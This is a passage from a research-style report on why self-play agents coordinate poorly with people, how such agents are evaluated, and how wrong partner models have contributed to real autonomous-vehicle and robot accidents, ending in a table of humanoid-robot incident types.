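The measure is limited as evidence about self-play. Off-belief learning is designed to avoid arbitrary codes, so an ordinary self-play agent could differ from people much more. The gap also shows only that players gain from unspoken information, so two groups with opposite codes could have identical gaps. A gap can even arise without any code, if a partner tends to point at playable cards.

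### How quickly people learn an agent's habits

People can learn some habits within minutes, as participants in the Overcooked user study did with the self-play agent's fixed route.

A single Hanabi code need not take long to learn either. Suppose a person gives a 5 per cent chance to the idea that "red" means "play your newest card", and otherwise assumes that it refers to the red card (the numbers are invented). Under the first reading, the agent plays its newest card after 80 per cent of such hints, and under the second after 10 per cent. If the agent does so twice, the person's belief in the first reading rises to

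0.05 × 0.8² / (0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.77

and after a third time to about 0.96. But the calculation helps only a person who has thought of that reading at all, and each surprise may lose one of the team's three lives. Wu's notes also describe several codes at once, including a green hint that seemed to warn against discarding the newest card.

The experiments give only weak evidence about how quickly people learn about a new partner. In the 2021 study, scores were significantly higher in the second set of three games than in the first (p = 0.009). The partner changed between sets, so this improvement cannot come from knowing a particular agent better, and it probably reflects practice with the game and the software. Learning about the partner should raise scores within each set, but the evidence for such a rise fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

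Fukushima and colleagues analysed an older collection of about 2,000 games that 228 people played, each with one of three rule-based agents assigned at random. The typical participant played only two games. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, choose hints by predicting how the person will respond, while the third, Outer, considers only the information a hint gives.

| Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap |
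|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 points |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 points |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 points |

Nominally, people took about the same risks with all three agents, but they failed about twice as often with Outer. The same people did worse with Outer than with the other two, so the difference isn't just due to who was paired with which agent. People may have done well with Full and Intentional without learning anything about them. Both tend to hint at playable cards, so a person who makes the ordinary assumption that a hint means "play this" does well from the start.

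People can also keep making that assumption when it does harm. When they played a card that none of these agents had hinted at, the literal chance of failure was 72.2 per cent and the actual rate was 84.3 per cent. When people played with each other, the figures were 68.5 and 22.3 per cent. People may have read signals into the agents' behaviour that the agents had not sent, although the figures alone can't establish this.

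None of these experiments was designed to measure how long people need to learn a self-play agent's conventions. In Siu and colleagues' two studies, participants played three or four games with each agent. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played only two rounds with each partner. A study that followed the same pairs for fifty games could answer the question for card players. But two drivers who meet only once at a junction have no chance to learn a convention that takes even three encounters to learn.

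### Unfamiliar situations as a rival explanation

An agent may fail with a stranger even when the stranger's conventions would have suited it. Gessler and colleagues show how with a variant of the Cat and Dog game. Alice sees the pet and presses any one of several buttons. Each button has an odd-numbered and an even-numbered light bulb, and the pet determines which of the two lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the pet. He can tell which pet it is from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses, so he needs no agreement with her.

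Self-play pairs still failed when Gessler and colleagues swapped their partners. The cause was poor state coverage, meaning that the agents had met too few of the possible situations in training. A Bob whose Alice always pressed the same button had seen only that button's bulbs and had never learned what the others meant. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have blamed a clash of conventions, because the Alices did have different habits.

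Gessler and colleagues then tested how much of the failure in Overcooked has this cause. They trained ten agents for each kitchen in the following way:

1. Pair every agent with every other and record their games.
2. Save every tenth situation from those games in a shared pool.
3. Train each agent further with a copy of itself, starting each game from a situation drawn at random from the pool.
4. Repeat the cycle ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for ordinary self-play.

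The agents never train with one another, but they practise in the situations that other agents get them into. The table shows the agents' average scores with copies of themselves and with the other agents.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: copies / others | Gap | With varied starts: copies / others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
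| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

Varied starts almost removed the gap in Forced Coordination and removed more than half of it in Counter Circuit. Most of the gap remained in Coordination Ring, perhaps because two cooks can circulate in either direction there, although the score with other agents still doubled. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage explains most of the failure in Overcooked, but the results support this better for Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit than for Coordination Ring.

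The experiment may also slightly overstate the case. All ten agents drew on the same pool for practice, which could have nudged them towards compatible habits as well as preparing them for surprises. The partners were other agents rather than people.

The results with people, though, fit the rival explanation. Gessler and colleagues tested the agents that Carroll and colleagues released, including the one trained with human data. When a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. Agents from separate self-play runs coordinate with one another almost without trouble in that kitchen, so incompatible conventions are an unlikely cause. In driving, too, self-play agents trained without human data collided far less often after longer training.

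State coverage explains less when partners have to exchange information. Gessler and colleagues repeated the test in OvercookedV2, where only one cook may know the recipe. Chirra and colleagues reproduce the scores:

| Layout | Ordinary self-play: copies / others | With varied starts: copies / others |
|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 |
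| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 |

Varied starts brought both a large improvement and a respectable score only in the simple Demo Cook layout. In the other layouts, the agents did badly with strangers even after meeting many more situations, because they could not work out what a stranger's signal meant from the situation alone.

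The most direct case of a misread convention comes from Hanabi. A level 5 off-belief agent fails in 0.8 per cent of its plays straight after a colour hint from a copy of itself. When Fukushima and Puphal paired it with a level 1 agent, which does not use colour hints to mean "play this", the rate rose to 13.3 per cent. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that the level 1 agent scores with a copy of itself. The level 5 agent's extra knowledge of conventions made the team worse, and much of the damage came when it saw an instruction that its partner had not given.

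Plain mistakes may also explain some of the lost points and poor ratings. In the 2025 experiment, participants could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they marked a card the agent had played, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card would fail. Such moves look like blunders under any convention, but some may have been signals, since Foerster and colleagues found that their agents sometimes played a card that would fail in order to tell the partner something. A person who doesn't know the agent's convention cannot tell such a signal from a mistake.

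### How much of the argument stands

Separate self-play runs reach different conventions when a task has several good options, as traffic and Hanabi do. This claim has the strongest support, though some tasks leave little room for conventions to differ.

There is good evidence that particular self-play conventions, such as the red-or-yellow hint, differ from what people expect, but weaker evidence that an agent's behaviour as a whole does. Expectations also vary between people. Beginners were content with an agent that experienced players disliked, and a finesse is obvious only to people who have been taught it. A designer therefore has to consider which people an agent will work with.

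Almost no studies have tested the claim that people cannot learn the conventions in time. The claim is reasonable for a single encounter on a road, but it could easily be wrong for someone who shares a kitchen with the same robot for a year.

Conventions explain only some of the lost points. They matter most where partners must signal to each other, while in much of the original Overcooked an agent first needs wider experience. Researchers could separate the two causes in an experiment with people by explaining the agent's conventions to half of the participants before they play. If those participants then do well, the conventions were the problem. If the agent still ends up standing in a corner, it needs more training.

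## Whether test scores show how an agent works with people

Researchers usually test an agent with other agents, with a human proxy, or with a few dozen volunteers for a few minutes each. The same agents can rank differently across these tests, and an agent that does well in all of them can still fail badly in a situation that none of them includes.

### Cross-play between agents

Wolski and colleagues found that agents trained with Other-Play on the card game Yokai can work together about as well across different implementations of the method as within one. They trained 176 policies from 22 implementations and kept the 11 implementations whose agents averaged at least 5 points when playing with copies of themselves.

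The Other-Play experiment supports using cross-play to test whether firms that agree on a method, but write their own code, will end up with compatible agents. It doesn't show how these agents would work with people, because every partner was another Other-Play agent. Hanabi agents that play almost perfectly with agents from other training runs can still do very badly with a bot that follows human players' conventions.

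Researchers often also report the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that an agent works well with unfamiliar partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, train an agent with partners that lose points for entering certain situations and therefore find other ways to do the task. In the Overcooked kitchen Counter Circuit, their agents averaged 246 points with copies of themselves and 168 with agents from other training runs, a gap of 78. Agents trained with GAMMA averaged 66 and 74, a gap of 8. The state-blocking agents are better partners for a stranger despite their larger gap. GAMMA's gap is small because its agents do poorly with everyone.

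Cross-play results also depend on which partners the researcher chooses. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, used a version of the game Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters. They trained main-engine agents with four kinds of partner. One kind, the constrained partners, had human-like reaction delays and could not detect small changes in speed or tilt. These are the agents' average scores with partners they had not met:

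| Agent's training partners | New partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population of trained agents | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| One partner, trained jointly | 242.7 | 222.7 |

The agent trained with constrained partners ranks last in the first column and first in the second. Neither ranking is fair to all four agents, because every agent did worst with the constrained partners. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents on the same partners, which neither agent had trained with, this agent did about as well as the population and Fictitious Co-Play agents.

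In October 2026, Simmons and colleagues also described a plan to test whether cross-play rankings hold with people. One hundred participants will each play 20 short games alone, 20 with each of four kinds of agent, and then 20 more alone. The study will use ten separately trained agents of each kind so that one lucky training run does not determine the result.

Even a successful study may leave much of the question open, because the cross-play scores support only one clear prediction, that people will do worst with the jointly trained agents. Across all the simulated partners, joint training averaged 228 points, and three of the methods averaged between 244 and 252.

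### What a clone keeps and what it loses

Testing an agent with a human proxy should show how the agent works with people better than testing it with another agent, provided that the proxy behaves like a person in the situations that matter. Fukushima and Puphal tested this condition in Hanabi with a clone trained on 1,700 human games. They measured the clone's convention gap, which is how much more often its plays succeed than a literal reading of the hints predicts. The clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so they paired it with a level 5 off-belief agent for 500 games and analysed only the clone's plays.

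The clone had learned the most common convention. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint about that card, its gap was 59.9 percentage points, close to the level 5 agent's 56.8. It did not reproduce what people do in rarer situations:

| Card played | People's gap | Clone's gap |
|---|---|---|
| After a colour hint about a different card | 61.3 points | −5.7 points |
| After a rank hint about a different card | 41.1 points | −8.1 points |
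| Newest card, with no hint about it | 48.8 points | −32.0 points |

A negative gap means that the plays failed more often than the literal reading predicts. The clone had learned to sometimes play a card that nobody had hinted at, but not when people do it. Unhinted plays of the newest card made up only about 1 per cent of the training data. A second clone, trained in the same way on games between level 5 agents, kept most of those agents' conventions, so cloning can work for behaviour that appears often enough.

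The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human clone. The figures for people come from games with other people, who use a hint about one card to say something about another, which the clone's partner rarely does. Real people also misjudged unhinted cards when they played with rule-based agents, so a person might also make some of the clone's mistakes with the same partner.

Larger datasets also help. As the training set for the level 5 clone grew from 1,858 games to 20,000, the correlation between its pattern of gaps and its source's rose from 0.84 to 0.97. The proxies in the Hanabi challenge run by Dizdarević and colleagues learned from far more human games than this clone, then improved through self-play. They may have kept the rarer conventions, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them. Without that test, a high score with a proxy is good evidence only that an agent can handle what people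 do often.

Designers can check a proxy directly by comparing its behaviour with people's. Simmons and colleagues had 20 people play Lunar Lander alone, then compared their play with that of the researchers' constrained partners and ordinary agents on 22 features. On their distance measure, two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average. The constrained partners were 4.12 from the people, and the ordinary agents were 7.41 from them.

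Much of the improvement came from the constrained partners pressing the side thrusters less often. They pressed them 1.62 times a second, compared with 0.94 for people and 6.12 for the ordinary agents. But people and the ordinary agents both left the controls untouched 45 per cent of the time, and the constrained partners did so only 31 per cent of the time. A proxy can therefore be more human overall but less human in how much time it spends idle, which may be the important difference for an agent that has to cope with a partner who pauses.

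### Choosing test partners for the skills they demand

Another approach is to test an agent with a deliberately varied set of partners. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, build such a set as follows:

1. Give a simulated partner its own preferences by adding rewards or penalties for certain events to the usual score. It might, for example, enjoy fetching dishes. Train it together with a second agent that cares only about the usual score and so learns a best response to it.
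2. Repeat this with many different preferences, and count how often each event happens in the best responses' play.
3. Select the partners whose best responses differ most from one another, and add less skilled copies of them from earlier in training.
4. Pair the agent under test with each selected partner, and divide its score by the best response's score with that partner.

The third step looks at best responses because a test with ten partners who all need the same help would measure one skill ten times. The last step divides the agent's score by the best response's score to allow for weak partners. In an invented example, an agent scores 100 with a skilled partner and 36 with a slow one, while the best responses score 200 and 40. The agent achieved 50 per cent of the possible score with the skilled partner and 90 per cent with the slow one, so it did better with the slow partner despite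 the lower raw score.

Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their scores with people in two Overcooked kitchens. They then measured how well other tests reproduced that order, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's selection | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
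| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

These results favour ZSC-Eval, although two rankings of five methods are limited evidence. Plain self-play came last in every test, so the tests differed only in how they ordered the other four methods. A designer also has to list the relevant events in advance, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to do completely. They limit how many preferences a partner can have and keep the usual score in the partner's reward to exclude sabotage and very unusual behaviour, but an agent in a real kitchen could encounter very unusual behaviour, for example from a toddler.

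### High scores with little cooperation

A test with real people removes doubts about the proxy, but people can hide an agent's faults by working around them. The team's score does not show whether the agent helped or the person did everything, so Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) measured how far each partner's actions depended on the other's in *Who is Helping Whom?*.

One analysis describes every action by the conditions it needs and the effects it has. Two actions are interdependent if one cook's action creates a condition that the other cook's later action needs. For example, in Counter Circuit, one cook puts an onion on the middle counter, and the other picks it up and puts it in the pot. The pair counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks have not simply passed it back and forth.

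Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with agents trained by four methods. The score and the number of constructive handovers were strongly correlated (0.81) in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can deliver a soup alone, but the correlation was only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything.

The strong correlation follows almost directly from how the game is scored. Each soup in Forced Coordination earns 20 points and needs four handovers, because three onions and a dish must be passed across the counter. Teams with an agent trained by COLE, a method that updates its population of partners as training proceeds, averaged 56.87 points. That is 2.84 soups, which need 11.37 handovers, the same average that Biswas and colleagues measured.

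Counter Circuit is more informative. Teams with the COLE agent delivered about 3.8 soups there with only 1.89 constructive handovers, although passing every onion across the counter would have taken more than 11 handovers. People often put down objects that the agent could have used, and the four agents ignored between 70 and 98 per cent of them. Some of those objects may not have been offers, since people also put onions down when the pot is full.

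A test with a scripted partner avoids that ambiguity. The partner kept placing onions on the counter for the agent to cook, and the COLE agent ignored 89 per cent of them. The HSP and Fictitious Co-Play agents used none and delivered no soup, although people in an earlier study had preferred a partner trained with Fictitious Co-Play. Both agents could have cooked alone in this kitchen, so the unfamiliar objects on the counter may have disrupted their behaviour.

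Working separately can be fine, since a household may only want its two cooks to stay out of each other's way. The measure is most useful when a person tries to cooperate and the agent does not respond, which a good team score can hide.

The study also shows how unstable rankings can be. These are the average scores of the four agents in Counter Circuit with a human proxy and with people, alongside the order that Wang and colleagues found with people in the same kitchen:

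| Method | With proxy | With people | Order in Wang and colleagues' human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76.2 | 4th |
| MEP | 140 | 50.0 | 3rd |
| HSP | 160 | 41.1 | 1st |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 100 | 22.6 | 2nd |

The HSP agent did best with the proxy but scored only a quarter as much with people. The agents rank in nearly opposite orders in the two human tests. Both tests could still be right, because the participants differed and the agents may have come from different training runs. But a benchmark that perfectly matches the results of one small human study might not have matched those of another.

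### Blocked moves and one-minute games

Researchers can also count events that matter to people regardless of the score. In their human study, Kang and colleagues counted how often the person and the agent blocked each other's movement per delivery. After each game, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they and the agent had coordinated well. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, covering seven training methods in five kitchens, without knowing how their partner had been trained. The agents trained with state blocking scored highest in every kitchen. Averaged across the kitchens, they also had the fewest blocked moves per delivery and the highest ratings.

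Blocked moves are closer to a safety measure than soups are. Dividing them by deliveries suits a test of efficiency, but it can hide how often people get in the agent's way. A team with six blocked moves and three deliveries has a rate of 2, and a team with six blocked moves and six deliveries has a rate of 1, although partners blocked each other equally often in both teams. A designer worried about injuries would also want to know the number per minute and who moved into whose path. A blocked move in the game wastes a moment, but a collision with a real robot could be anything from a light touch to one that breaks a wrist, and each would add one to the count.

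Each participant spent only one minute with each method in each kitchen, which is long enough to notice an agent that gets stuck but too short to show how people's behaviour changes as they get used to an agent.

### How a better average can hide a worse tail

Suppose two kitchen robots each play ten games. Robot A scores 100 in nine and 0 in the tenth, while robot B scores 80 every time. A has the higher average, 90 against 80. Most households would still prefer A if its bad game was a ruined dinner, but if A knocked someone over, a score of 0 badly understates the harm. If that game were scored below −100, A's average would fall below B's.

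Some ways of summarising scores would leave out the bad game. ZSC-Eval averages only the middle half of an agent's results across partners, which makes comparisons between methods more stable. For these ten games, that average is 100 for A and 80 for B. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the spread of the results, but the range they suggest covers only the middle half too.

Even a larger human study can miss rare but dangerous failures. In Kang and colleagues' study, people played 200 games with each method. If an agent fails dangerously once in every 1,000 games, the chance of seeing no such failure in 200 games is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. If 10,000 households each used that agent once a day, it would fail dangerously about ten times a day.

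Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, made an early attempt to test agents directly in rare situations. They first paired agents with people, but differences between the people made the results too noisy to use without very large samples. They then borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers write down unusual inputs and check that the program handles each one correctly.

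Researchers wrote ten kinds of test for agents that play Overcooked. Some put the agent in an odd situation, such as holding the wrong object or working in a kitchen with an unusual number of things on the counters. Others gave it an awkward partner. In one, the partner insists on delivering a soup while the agent stands in the way, and the agent passes if it moves. In another, the partner stops moving, as a person might after leaving the keyboard, and the agent has to notice and take over the work. Each test had several starting positions, because moving an object slightly could change what a trained agent did.

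No trained agent scored above 65 per cent. A hand-designed planner scored 86 per cent on the tests of odd situations, 75 per cent on the tests that required memory, and 95 per cent on the remaining tests with awkward partners. So the tests could be passed, and the trained agents failed in many situations that a person would find easy.

When Knott and colleagues started training games from situations recorded in human play, the agents generally passed more tests, but their average score with 20 simulated partners stayed the same or fell. A researcher who looked only at that average would have had no reason to keep the change.

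Unit tests cover only situations someone has thought of, and Knott and colleagues left out situations where the right action was unclear. They point out that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. Designers can add a test when they find a new failure, but they also need to decide how much each test matters. In an overall pass rate, failing to pick up an onion counts as much as failing to move out of someone's way.

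## How a wrong model of a person can cause physical harm

An agent that fails to move out of someone's way loses a few points in Overcooked, but it can injure someone on a road or a factory floor. It therefore has to predict what people will do far more accurately in those places.

Suppose that a driverless car reaches a junction as a person approaches from the side (the numbers are invented). Going first is worth 1 to the car if the person yields and −100 if not, and waiting is worth 0. If the person yields with probability *p*, going first is worth

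*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

on average, which is above 0 only when *p* exceeds 100/101, or about 99 per cent. A car whose partner model puts the chance at 99.5 per cent expects to gain about 0.5, so it goes. If the true chance is 95 per cent, going is worth about −4. The model is wrong by only 4.5 percentage points. If a mismatch cost 1 point instead of 100, the threshold would be 50 per cent and the same error would not change what the car should do.

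Testing a model to this accuracy takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that people yield more than 99 per cent of the time, an engineer would have to see about 300 people yield in a row. A loss of 100 is also low for a collision. With a loss of 10,000, the threshold rises to 99.99 per cent, and the engineer would have to see about 30,000 people yield in a row.

An estimate that is right on average can be wrong for a particular vehicle. If one approaching vehicle in 20 is a bus, and buses yield 95 per cent of the time while other vehicles yield 99.74 per cent of the time, the overall rate is 99.5 per cent. The car should still wait for every bus, because one bus in 20 won't yield.

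### Misjudging who will give way

A Google self-driving car made this kind of mistake with a bus in Mountain View, California, on 14 February 2016. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the company's own account, engineers had recently taught the cars to keep close to the kerb before turning right from a wide lane, as human drivers do, so that others could pass on the left. The car did this, but sandbags blocked its path and it had to stop. After other vehicles had passed, it moved back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the side of a bus travelling at 15 mph.

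Google's self-driving car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield, because the car was ahead of it. The failure was in the car's partner model rather than its perception. The test driver was watching the bus in the mirror and also expected it to yield, so human supervision gave no independent check. Engineers had taught the car one local driving habit, and following it put the car in a situation where it also needed to know how bus drivers behave. DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016) reports that the crash injured no one. Google then changed its software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield.

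A self-driving car can also crash because it wrongly predicts that another driver won't yield. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi predicted the other car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right. The other driver instead stopped to let the robotaxi go first. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox recalled 270 vehicles to update their software.

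This failure came from an overconfident partner model. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says that at speeds over 40 miles per hour the vehicle could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other vehicle's behaviour. A driver who slowly approaches a junction may be about to stop or about to pull out. A car that planned for both possibilities might have braked harder instead of steering towards the space it predicted would be free.

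In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. IMPO's *Cruise Updates Software for Autonomous Vehicles After Wreck* explains that the software predicted that an oncoming car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, so the robotaxi braked hard mid-turn. The oncoming car was going about 40 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone. Shepardson (2022), in *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*, reports that the crash injured two people and that regulators said the software could "incorrectly predict" an oncoming vehicle's path.

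The prediction was wrong but reasonable. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA (2022), the other car was in a lane reserved for right turns and buses, where most drivers would turn right. Shepardson notes that police reported the other vehicle was most at fault. A partner model built on the rules of the road works only with people who follow them, and people who don't are often the most dangerous.

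### A pedestrian the software did not allow for

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

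The software predicted where objects would go partly from how it classified them. It gave each class a typical goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane, but it gave none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from such a person's speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

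| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
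| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough for the SUV to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 243 feet away, and at its speed it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet, even within Uber's limits on automatic braking. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian and never predicted that she would keep walking across the road. Extending her path in a straight line would probably have been enough to predict the collision. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

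The partner model failed here much as a library of partner types does when it lacks the real partner's type. The software had predictions for things that drove along lanes and things that stayed still, and it kept treating her as one or the other. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

Several other things also had to go wrong. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then even the maximum permitted braking could not prevent the crash, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The SUV hit her at 39 miles per hour.

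The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also noted that the woman had crossed outside a crosswalk and that drugs had possibly impaired her judgment. Perception, prediction, emergency braking and supervision all failed, and any one of them might have saved her if it had worked, so the partner model was not the sole cause of the Tempe death.

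### A chess robot and a turn taken too soon

At a tournament in Moscow in July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm broke the finger of a seven-year-old opponent. The Washington Times (2022) describes a video in which the robot removes a chess piece and the boy quickly moves one of his own onto the same square. The robot reaches for the new piece and grips his finger instead. It took people about 15 seconds to free him.

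Officials blamed the boy for moving too soon. The Irish Times' *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (2022) quotes Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, as saying that the boy "did not realise he first had to wait". Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said organisers had told the children to wait until the robot finished, according to Information Age (2022). Both accounts could be true, since a child can hear a rule and still misjudge when it applies. To capture a piece, a robot arm has to lift it away and then move its own piece to the square, and the boy may have mistaken the first movement for the whole turn.

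The robot seems to have followed a fixed routine, probably with no model of its partner. The routine was safe only if everyone kept their hands away until the robot had finished. Human players rely on turn-taking too, but a person who feels a finger under their hand lets go. Maria O'Sullivan, a law academic at Monash University, told Information Age that the robot didn't appear to have a safety mechanism.

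The public evidence consists mostly of a short video and statements by officials of the federation that had rented the robot. CBS News' *Chess-playing robot breaks 7-year-old boy's finger during match in Russia* reports that the federation had rented it several times before without incident. Those earlier games showed only that the routine was safe with people who waited for the robot.

### When both wait or both move

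Two cars that meet where only one can pass face a more dangerous version of the corridor problem. The only evidence from the road that Hayler and colleagues cite is a video of two Waymo cars, which doesn't show how often such stand-offs happen or whether they lead to injuries.

A stand-off is safe for as long as both cars stay where they are. The danger comes when they try to end it. Suppose that each car starts moving in any given second with probability *q*, independently of the other. In that second, exactly one car starts with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*) and both start with probability *q*². The chance that the stand-off ends with both moving at once is therefore

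*q*² / (*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)) = *q* / (2 − *q*)

| Chance of starting each second | Average wait | Chance that both start together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 seconds | 33% |
| 10% | 5.3 seconds | 5.3% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 0.5% |

Identical cars that cannot communicate can lower the risk only by waiting longer. If both cars have a rule that tells them apart, such as priority for the car going uphill, they no longer have to trade delay for safety. Two slow cars that start together can usually detect each other and stop. The bus in Mountain View was moving too fast for that, and the collision is a documented case of both vehicles moving into the same space.

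Both sides can also follow their own rules correctly and still get in each other's way. Hammond, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) with an ambulance approaching from behind on a two-lane road. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described each simulated scene to both copies, and each then chose an action such as "move to right lane".

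The two models made conflicting moves that blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. Two copies without the special training blocked it in 2 of 40. Each trained model did what its own rules required, so the failures came from conflicting conventions rather than a lack of skill. The patient in the ambulance, who was not part of the pair, was the person at risk.

Hammond and colleagues call this a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. The models are now old, and a firm would normally teach its cars the rules of the country they drive in. The experiment is more relevant to driving habits that aren't written in any highway code, because a firm might not notice that its cars had learned different habits. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve many such problems, but not the ones that require split-second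 decisions.

### When people expect too much of the machine

Injuries can also happen because a person is wrong about the machine, rather than the machine about the person as in the crossing example. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles within five days. In the first crash, in Las Vegas, the rider was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the Zoox vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it, according to a recall document published by NHTSA.

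A rider who sees a clear road ahead of a car does not expect it to brake hard. The Zoox software made the first mistake, either in perceiving the cyclist or in predicting what the cyclist would do. The unnecessary stop then led to a crash because the rider behind didn't expect it. Waiting is worth 0 in the crossing example, but on a real road, stopping can also be dangerous if the person behind doesn't expect it.

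The NTSB lists 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the one in Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The way the test vehicles braked may have surprised some of those drivers. But human drivers also rear-end one another, and the figures include no comparison with ordinary cars on the same roads.

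Designers sometimes rely on people to compensate for what the machine does. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (December 2025) concerns Zoox vehicles that crossed the lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections and sometimes stopped in front of the oncoming lane. It describes the danger as the possibility that oncoming road users would not notice or react. A driver coming round a bend does not have the time that Overcooked players had to learn a self-play agent's fixed route and step aside.

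The operator in Tempe also relied too much on the machine. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB describes such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber's vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, so she had reason to think nothing would happen.

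Uber's design treated the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but didn't alert her when the software began its one-second delay before braking. The operator and the software were each, in effect, relying on the other to brake. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's designers also had a wrong model of a person, because they assumed that someone could watch a machine work correctly for hours and still react within a second.

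### Humanoid robots

Factories have traditionally avoided this problem by keeping people away from robots. The accidents that still happened had little to do with wrong predictions, because most industrial robots repeat the same movements whether or not someone is in the way. The Irish Times reports that a one-tonne robot arm crushed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, and that a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany killed a 22-year-old contractor in 2015. It also cites a study that put deaths from industrial robots in the United States at one a year.

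Humanoid robots are meant to work among people, so they have more opportunities to misjudge them. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, sorted 126 events involving people and humanoids into 12 types:

| Type of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Robot falls onto a person | 18 |
| Arm or torso strikes a person | 15 |
| Movement based on a perception error | 13 |
| Crushing or pinching during a handover | 12 |
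| Dropped object or tool | 11 |
| Leg swings into a person | 10 |
| Conflict over where to walk | 9 |
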